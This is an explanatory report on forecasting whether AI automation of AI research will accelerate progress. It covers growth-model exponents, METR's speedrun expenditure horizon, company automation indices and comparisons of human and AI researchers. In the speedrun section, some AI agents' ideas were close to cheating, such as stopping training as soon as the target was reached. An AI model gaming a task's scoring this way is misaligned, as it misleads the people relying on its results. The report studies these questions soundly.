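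The slow version depends on a low σ and on research returns of one-third, a figure taken from Bloom and colleagues. The paper is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT's answers for its history of which tasks machines took over. It also models a whole economy that accumulates capital, so its dates are weak evidence about AI laboratories. It is relevant here because the speed at which machines take over new tasks can matter as much as how good they are at the old ones.

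*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. The required speed can be quantified.

### Two conditions for acceleration

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the standard equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The standard equation implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

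His model holds fixed both the number of human researchers, L, and the compute that runs AI researchers. AI labour, X, is the number of human researchers whose work that compute can do, and u is the share of tasks that only humans can do. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so σ is below 1. Two limits follow:

- Research effort can't exceed L + X, the total supply of human and AI labour.
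- It also can't exceed L × u^(−1/(1−σ)), the most that L people could support if AI labour were unlimited.

If a laboratory has 100 human researchers and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks can never raise research effort above that of about 590 people, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, that limit rises to about 37,000. But even then, if the laboratory only has enough compute for the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers, research effort can't exceed that of 1,100 people, counting the 100 humans.

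Progress accelerates in the long run only if both limits rise fast enough. The derivation resembles the one for r:

1. As technology improves, AI labour X rises as A^η, and the human-only share u falls as A^(−μ).
2. The first limit therefore eventually rises as A^η, and the second rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)).
3. In the long run, research effort follows whichever limit rises more slowly.
4. The growth rate of A keeps rising only if λη/β and λμ/((1−σ)β) are both above 1.

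The first ratio, which Tadepalli calls the efficiency returns, is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second, the capability returns, is the number of times the human limit doubles. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks left to humans hold research back, while if only capability does, the laboratory spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency, not capability.

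In this model, acceleration can be self-sustaining if automation spreads quickly enough, even though the share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero.

### Measuring efficiency returns

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns the same way as r, by dividing efficiency growth by staff growth. Efficiency grew by about 0.92 log points a year and staff by 0.86, which gives 1.07. So each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the next doubling requires.

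Small changes in the inputs matter when the result is this close to 1. The efficiency figure is the earlier average that includes the very slow rate for gains that don't depend on scale. Leaving out that rate would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort would raise the growth of research effort to about 1.15 log points a year, Tadepalli's upper value, and lower the returns to 0.80.

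### Measuring capability returns with time horizons

Nobody has published a list of all AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead infers the human-only share from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The calculation has five steps:

1. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
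2. Count tasks by the hours they take, so that one eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks. The human-only share is then the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.
3. Assume that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work.
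4. Multiply k by the growth of the time horizon. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year, but only about 46 percent of that growth came from software. The rest came from more training compute, which would stop growing if chips were fixed. The human-only share therefore shrinks by about 1.16 log points a year, to less than a third of its previous size.
5. Divide by the growth of research staff times (1−σ). With a σ of 0.61, taken from *GATE*, the capability returns are about 3.45.

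On these figures, AI is taking over new tasks much faster than acceleration requires. But the estimate of k is uncertain. It comes from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours, and k falls to 0.52 when Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks above one hour. The longest task took 18.5 hours. As AI improves, humans are left with ever longer tasks, so the forecast increasingly depends on task lengths that nobody has measured.

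Changing only k to that value, or only σ to zero, would give capability returns of about 1.4, which is still above 1. Making both changes would lower them to about 0.5. No one has directly estimated how easily research tasks replace one another, so a very low σ can't be ruled out.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and require little knowledge of the surrounding project. If AI does worse on messier work of the same length, the method overstates how much research AI can do today. It would overstate the speed of automation only if performance were improving more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

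### What the simulation found

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the six uncertain inputs from ranges based on published evidence. The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend further down than up.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
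| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the draws. So if the model is right, the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is more likely to limit progress than the tasks AI can't do.

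The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. In this model, better data on inference efficiency would therefore reduce uncertainty more than a better estimate of σ would.

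The 49 percent is the share of draws that meet both conditions, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. He stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The inputs come from different periods, as they do in the simpler estimates of r. If AI systems become much better than people at choosing research directions, the model counts that only as an efficiency gain, and it doesn't apply once AI can do all of the research.

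The model's largest omission is experimental compute. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so they never have to wait for an experiment. If experiments are essential, they must also become cheaper fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Requiring the same draws to meet this third condition could lower the 49 percent figure but not raise it.

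## Comparing AI and human researchers on the same work

Models of bottlenecks rely on an assumption about how much of a person's research an AI system can do. A more direct approach is to give people and AI systems the same problem and compare what they achieve. The comparison can measure progress per dollar, per hour of work or per unit of computing power, or only the best result regardless of the resources used, and the choice of measure may change who comes out ahead.

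Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which human researchers and AI agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked on the same AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent but used more working time, 800 hours in total, and about $18,000 of compute.

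The table assumes that each researcher worked 40 hours at $150 an hour. It leaves out the researchers' own compute, for which Anthropic gives no figure.

| Yardstick | Two researchers | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best result (share of the gap closed) | 23% | 97% |
| Percentage points per hour of work | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Percentage points per $1,000 | 1.9 | 5.4 |

The AI agents got the better result and achieved more per dollar, but the human researchers made more than twice as much progress per hour of work. A laboratory can run many agents at once, so it will usually care more about cost than hours. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

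### The expenditure horizon

Progress per dollar also changes with the size of the budget. In two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), AI agents outperformed people on small budgets and fell behind on large ones. METR (July 2026) proposed a measure based on this pattern, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget.

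METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 140 hours and made training 9.8 percent faster, or about 14 hours per 1 percent speedup. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and the related discussion. These estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR scaled them up by 58 percent, which gave about 16 hours per 1 percent speedup. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

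The true figure may well be higher, because the estimate leaves out the work of outside researchers whose published ideas the contributors used, and the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas in general. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours on such thinking and talking in a year when he set 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, compared with an average of 24 hours of direct work per record in the interviews.

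METR then started six AI models from record 78, at which training took 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments, and had 32 H100 chips available. METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The four models with real gains had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300.

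These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1 percent speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold rise in the human cost lengthens the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, because the agents found most of their improvements fairly early and few later. People overtake the agent almost at once if human work is cheap, but if it is expensive, the agent stays ahead until long after it has stopped finding improvements. The horizon is then what people would have charged for everything the agent found. The $14,400 figure is more than the planned budget for a run, so it presumably depends on the assumption that further spending would have achieved nothing.

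A laboratory should stop using the agent well before the horizon. Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup, and an agent finds a 1 percent speedup for its first $1,000 and another 0.2 percent for the next $2,000. People would also have charged $3,000 for the total 1.2 percent, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. But its second step cost $10,000 per 1 percent, four times the human price. The laboratory would save $1,500 by stopping the agent after $1,000 and hiring people for the remaining 0.2 percent. METR calls this amount the cost saving and considers it a slightly better measure of an agent's economic value, though harder to estimate.

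An agent can be better value than a person for the first $1,000, but ten such runs may not be better value for $10,000. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, much as a short apple picker can reach only the low branches, so a second run finds little that the first one missed. GPT-5.5, for instance, produced about 650 variants of the code, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

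The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50 percent of that from GPT-5.5. Some of the other ideas were close to cheating, such as stopping the training the first time the model reached the target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but liked one in which GPT-5.5 timed the steps of its own training runs and rebuilt the data loader, which was slow.

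The human researchers achieved far more per unit of computing power. The two contributors whom METR interviewed spent a combined $6,000 to $8,000 on computing to set 25 records. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, so a run that used its whole budget spent $7,000 to $9,000 on them, for gains equivalent to one or two human records. METR attributes much of this cost to its own setup, which kept 32 chips available to the agents whether or not they needed them. It expects a better setup to cut the cost considerably without raising the maximum speedup much.

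METR estimates all human work on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone have so far made little difference to it. An earlier note from April, METR (2026), examined the first 77 records and found four that credit an AI agent together with a human. None of the four contained a deep idea, though they looked much like typical human records of the same period. In one, the agent discovered that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The list of records doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much help the agents had.

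The human record also gives evidence about the returns to research. While training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, the labour needed for each further 1 percent speedup hardly changed. That would put β close to zero and make r very high. METR doubts that the labour requirement would stay this steady over a wider range. Its own data support that doubt, because a 1 percent speedup cost only about $200 in the early months, when contributors mostly imported known techniques.

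The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and developers have since released stronger ones. If an agent's returns on a research problem no longer diminished faster than people's, the agent might stay better value at every budget and have no finite horizon. On that problem, AI would then have reached what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability, since it could match human researchers at equal cost.

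### Where agents win

Agents do much better on a task that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup was about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

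Measured in doublings, as in growth models, Claude made almost three times as much progress as the person, not 13 times as much. Its 52-fold speedup is 5.7 doublings, and the person's 4-fold speedup is two. Anthropic gives no figure for what a person would achieve in a week.

AI sped up one piece of training code 52-fold and another, similar piece by only 1.5 percent, probably because the first had more room for improvement. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on this room, and that nobody should read it as a speedup of real training. By record 78, contributors to the speedrun had already removed most of the obvious waste. AI agents are evidently very good at optimising code that nobody has optimised before, which is useful in a laboratory that writes new code every day. They had much less to add to code that experts had worked on for two years, which is probably a better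 guide to how much they would improve a company's main training software.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers on a set of safety problems. Each problem was a known fault in a small language model, such as flattering the user or stating things it has reason to think are false. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw how it scored on several benchmarks. The 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising a method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented.

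The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, whereas Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, excluding chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea.

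Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The agents could test a method, see its score and try again, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they performed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, while the researchers supplied only about four ideas per fault. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random variation would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

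Chance can't explain the whole result, because the top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the experiment mainly shows the value of being able to test 150 ideas. A researcher with the same testing system might have done much better, but would have cost more than $4 an hour.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave new agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is some evidence against the view that people still supply the essential ideas. But the experiment only covered faults for which people had already built benchmarks, and both groups of agents began by reading a survey of earlier human research.

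AI agents cost much less than people for work they can do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their time horizon, the length at which they succeed half the time, for about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the average cost per success is closer to 6 percent. That is still cheap, as long as telling the successes from the failures takes little work.

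### Research without a fixed score

In all these tasks, a program can measure success. Research also involves deciding what to try. To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

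The person had chosen badly at each of these moments, so the test favours the model. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments at which the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If those two rates held for all bad and all good decisions, about two-thirds of people's decisions would have to be bad for Mythos Preview to match them overall. The test is better evidence that the models have improved than that they now outperform researchers.

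A harder test is to give an agent a whole research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is working with data unlike what it has seen before. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its running costs and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

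One paper scored 2 points out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed did not expect this. The agents had also started from sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had tried first, but they dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

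Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unspent, so comparing results per dollar would not be useful here. An agent's low cost doesn't matter if it can't answer the question however much it spends. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same faults.

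Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The original authors had spent far longer on their questions and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team published the reviews, and the detailed agent logs for one of the two papers, so that others can check its interpretation.

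AI systems have had papers accepted, including one that passed the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such cases, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

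Anthropic and the sceptics disagree largely about how much of AI research is of this open-ended kind. Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents can beat experts where a program scores the result. Among other cases, they cite the company Prime Intellect, which ran a large automated search on the NanoGPT speedrun and reported exceeding its human baseline. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI consists of incremental work like this, and that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know what share of frontier development depends on open-ended research, and nobody has measured it. If the share is small, agents that can't write a good paper might still speed up AI progress a great deal.

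### How much people still do

By the companies' own figures, their AI systems are somewhere between a tool and a replacement for human researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its own measurements showed it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision.

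All categories of research activity at OpenAI have increased since the start of the year, according to a company chart in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The increase doesn't show how much time AI agents saved, which depends on how much help they needed. If a person has to step in for ten minutes during an eight-hour task, the saving is large, but if the person has to rethink the approach, it may be small. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that another OpenAI measure shows how much work the company gives to agents, but not how many researchers they could replace.

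Anthropic published a comparable index in the same month. It rates research and development work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least did large portions under close direction in more than 90 percent of the work, and it did none of the work without a person involved.

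The index has risen quickly, but it measures the share of tasks Claude does, not how much more research gets done. If Claude took over a quarter of all tasks and did them at the same speed and cost as people, the index would rise to 25 percent, but research would go no faster.

### Surveys and trials of assistance

Other studies estimate how much more a researcher achieves with AI than without it. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees of Anthropic's research teams was that they achieved about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers gave a figure of around two times, and METR advises great caution with both figures.

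People are not good at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers using the AI tools of the time worked more slowly than those without them, and the same research showed that developers can overestimate how much they benefit from AI. The slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of today's much stronger models, which METR considers very difficult to measure accurately in an experiment.

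AI can make researchers much more productive while replacing very few of them. In another survey at Anthropic, which METR cites, only 4 of 18 respondents thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it. Making a researcher four times as productive is not equivalent to adding three AI researchers, because the extra output still depends on the researcher's time. Whether acceleration can sustain itself with a fixed number of people depends on how far output can keep growing without more of their time.

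### Why faster tasks add less to total research effort

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that writing code used to take 40 percent of an engineer's time and now takes an eighth as long, while everything else takes as long as before. The same work then takes 65 percent of the original time, so the engineer gets about 1.5 times as much done. Even if writing code took no time at all, the gain would be less than 1.7 times, because the other work would still take as long as before. Anthropic's staff already have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

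The amount of code can also grow faster than its value, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When a task becomes easier, people do more of it, including work that wasn't worth doing before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that is $1.2 million of labour. But Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes were presumably worth less than $1.2 million to the company, and counting them as four years of research would overstate Claude's contribution.

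Even if every researcher really became four times as productive, research would not go four times as fast, because labour is only part of research effort. If staff account for a third of effort and the supply of compute stays the same, four times the labour raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. A twofold gain, as in METR's survey, raises it by a factor of about 1.26. If researchers who work faster also repeat more of one another's work, so that λ is 0.75, the rate of discovery rises by about 41 percent with the fourfold gain and 19 percent with the twofold gain.

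On these assumptions, researchers would have to become at least eight times as productive for progress to double in speed. AI could lower that number by also making experiments more informative, while a strict shortage of experiments would raise it.

The calculation helps to reconcile the fourfold estimate with Anthropic's September 2026 finding that its overall pace had not doubled in a sustained way. Todd reached a similar view of the whole field in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he judged that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

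Whitfill and Cunningham consider how much better models speed up algorithmic progress to be the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop. A good experiment would give some researchers AI assistance on a hard optimisation problem and others none, then compare the two groups' progress at each level of spending. METR's study of the speedrun measured people and agents only separately, although most AI research now combines them.

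## Choosing and defending the exponents in a model

A forecast of AI-driven research needs values for λ, β and several other quantities, and most of them come from studies of something else. Borrowing of this kind is unavoidable, but it goes wrong in predictable ways. A modeller can catch most of the errors by working in a fixed order:

1. Decide what counts as a doubling of output.
2. Match each exponent to the input in the study it came from.
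3. Match the period of the evidence to the period of the forecast.
4. Take r from data before splitting it into λ and β.
5. Set a range for every value.
6. Test which value drives the result.

### What counts as a doubling

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates software progress after AI has taken over all AI research, with computing power fixed. They define a doubling of software as an improvement that helps as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would, so a more capable model counts as some number of extra copies.

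Their evidence uses a different measure, training efficiency in computer vision, which doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They adjust that figure in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Calculation | Return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better training also makes models more capable | 1.4 × 2 | 2.8 |
| Progress after pretraining | 2.8 × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | judgement | 3 |
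| Researchers can't move on to larger scales of hardware | 3 × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements will be gone by 2030 | 1.7 − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden define r as λ/β multiplied by labour's share of research effort, whereas r usually means λ/β alone. Their central values are λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and a labour share of 0.5, so λ/β is 2.4 and their r is 1.2. Their r measures the return to labour when experimental compute stays fixed, and progress accelerates if it is above 1.

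The change of measure raised the return almost threefold in the first two steps. It must also raise the speed of progress by the same factor, and it does, because those steps shortened software's doubling time from eight or nine months to three.

In an appendix, they count only how many copies of the same model a chip can run. The 1.4 falls to about 1 because training gains only partly reduce the compute needed to run a model, but more efficient ways of running models raise it to between 1 and 2. They conclude that the return is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in capability. But this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together cut the main estimate by 70 percent. The same cuts would reduce the efficiency-only return to between 0.3 and 0.6, so their case for acceleration depends on treating gains in capability as equivalent to running more copies.

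*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects such a conversion because it implies that enough mediocre researchers could replace an outstanding one. Davidson answers, in a public discussion of the forecast, that the model needs only small steps. One can estimate how many average researchers would match a slightly better one, then assume that each further step in ability speeds up progress by the same proportion. He concedes that no real laboratory could keep gaining from ever more copies, and hopes that two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. The dispute depends mainly on whether steps beyond the best human are worth as much as steps within the human range, and there is no data on that.

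### Dollars and researchers

*GATE* uses two values of λ because it measures research input in two ways. The first, 0.4, comes from the chess engine Stockfish and describes how discovery responds to research labour. *GATE* divides it by returns of 1.25 to get β = 0.32. But the model's equation takes dollars of research spending, so λ has to be converted. *GATE* assumes that 1 percent more spending adds only about 0.35 percent to research labour, which gives λ = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

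β stays at 0.32 because it describes how much harder the next improvement gets, which doesn't depend on whether one counts researchers or dollars. So the two values of λ are consistent, but they answer different questions.

| | Labour as the input (λ = 0.4) | Dollars as the input (λ = 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| Gain in the growth rate from doubling the input | 32% | 10% |
| Gain in the growth rate from ten times the input | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
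| Input needed to keep growth steady while efficiency doubles | 1.7 times as much | 4.9 times as much |

A modeller who missed the change of input might divide 0.14 by 1.25 and get a β of 0.11. With that β, constant spending would still sustain 46 percent of the initial growth rate after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, compared with 11 percent under *GATE*'s actual β.

The opposite mistake, using 0.4 with dollars and leaving the rest of the equation unchanged, gives an absurd initial growth rate of about 23,000 percent a year. The paper's table of software parameters could cause a less obvious error because it lists 0.0625 as the default for λ, apparently because somebody swapped the default with the lower bound. With that value, software would initially improve by 12 percent a year, not the 70 percent the model's builders intended. Recalculating the initial growth rate catches both errors.

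The factor of 0.35 may not stay constant either. Doubling a research budget doesn't double the supply of good human researchers, but it could nearly double the number of AI researchers a company runs. If so, λ would rise from 0.14 towards 0.4 as AI took over the work. *GATE* keeps λ constant during a simulation but lets users set it as high as 1, and describes low values as a way to get more conservative results.

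### Old evidence and later forecasts

The last adjustment in Davidson and Houlden's table is needed because their evidence describes past research, while the simulation starts only once AI can do all of the research. They assume that the return declines evenly to zero as software approaches a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, and that ordinary progress will cover three of the ten by 2030. They therefore subtract about 0.5 from their estimate of the return.

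In another version of the simulation, AI's contribution to research grows gradually over five years before it takes over completely. Some of the easy improvements are used up during the simulation, so subtracting 0.5 at the start would count the same loss twice. Davidson and Houlden therefore start with a return of 1.7, and they put the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of ten years of AI progress within a single year rises from 18 to 32 percent. Davidson says this version would have produced a slower explosion with unchanged parameters, so the increase comes from the starting values, not the gradual start.

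The adjustment for hardware scale is less convincing. It compares two estimates of how quickly image classifiers became more efficient, one with a doubling time of 9 months and the other with 16. The slower estimate is for a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to researchers exploiting new scales of hardware, but some of it could come from the studies' different methods. Without this adjustment, the final return would be about 2.1.

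### The ratio before its parts

Growth data constrain the ratio of the exponents much more tightly than either exponent alone. Davidson and Houlden therefore sample the labour-only return and the effect of parallel labour on the pace of research from separate ranges, then calculate β from the two. They answer the objection that β is more fundamental by arguing that, if the evidence supports a ratio of 2, a high sampled value for the effect of labour should come with a high β.

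Fixing β at 0.25 would have distorted their results. The exponent for parallel labour runs from 0.15 to 0.6 in their simulation, so the labour-only return would have varied from 0.6 to 2.4 solely because of uncertainty about how much researchers duplicate one another's work.

*GATE* also starts from the ratio of λ to β, but its ratio of 1.25 is a round figure for several kinds of software, while its λ of 0.4 is for chess alone. Using the chess ratio of 0.83 as well would raise β from 0.32 to 0.48 and bring the labour version of r below 1. *GATE* says that it follows the chess data only weakly, which is fair, but the resulting pair of exponents doesn't describe any field anyone has studied.

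### How wide a range?

Davidson and Houlden run their simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Parameter | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Labour-only return | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

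They put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60 percent, because 58 percent of the second row's range, 0.4 to 3.6, lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. Changing one of the earlier judgements would change this estimate substantially.

Take the cut from 4 to 3 for experimental compute that stops growing. With labour's share at 0.5, the correct calculation is

labour-only return = observed return ÷ (1 + growth of experiments ÷ growth of researchers)

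The observed return should be cut by a quarter if useful experiments grew a third as fast as the research workforce. Davidson and Houlden argue that the cut should be modest because the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models has not grown. If useful experiments grew as fast as the workforce, the return should be halved. The final median would then be about 0.8, and the chance of acceleration about 40 percent.

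Even at their median, progress accelerates only briefly. The first doubling of software raises the pace by only about 3.5 percent, and the return drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

The ceiling on software efficiency is the least certain number in either model. *GATE* allows software to become between 50 and 100 million times as efficient as in 2025. Davidson and Houlden allow between a million and ten quadrillion times, counted from a later starting point. Both papers compare AI training with the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, which they put at about 10^24 operations. *GATE* cites an estimate that training human-level AI would take 10^36 operations, which is twelve orders of magnitude more than the brain uses, while Davidson and Houlden assume 10^28, which is four orders of magnitude more.

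Critics have accused Davidson and Houlden of false precision. One reader found no argument for limiting a possible improvement in the brain's learning algorithm to between 3 and 30 times, when 300 or three million times seemed no less likely. He worried that people would see a formal model with a simulation and assume that evidence supported it. Another argued that a calculation can't be more accurate than its worst input, so an honest guess would be better than a complicated process.

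Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper's length comes from trying to estimate each input from several angles. Writing the model down shows what the guesses imply and lets others substitute their own. He agreed that the uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the simulated range, and he removed the word "exactly" from the description of the paper's forecasts.

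He also tested the objection by raising the upper bound on gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from around 15 percent to around 25 percent. The objection therefore holds for the ten-year forecast, which depends on a ceiling nobody can estimate, but mostly fails for the three-year forecast.

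### Which value drives the result

The milder forecast has a different weakness. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as it has recently. An initial speed-up of six or more would achieve this without any further acceleration. The last column of the table shows the probabilities if the initial speed-up stayed constant, ignoring the ceiling.

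| Outcome | Simulation | Constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of progress within one year | 57% | 60% |
| Ten years within one year | 18% | 17% |
| Three years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| Ten years within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over one year, the feedback loop makes almost no difference to the totals, because progress speeds up in some draws and slows down in others, and the effects roughly cancel. The exponents matter for short bursts, where the simulation gives much higher probabilities than a constant speed-up would.

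The main result therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up, for which there is little evidence. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers' guesses about the effect imply that software progress would be 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when they considered each source of improvement separately. A calculation based on other researchers' guesses about working with less compute gives 21. The model's exponents give 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3 and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy gains.

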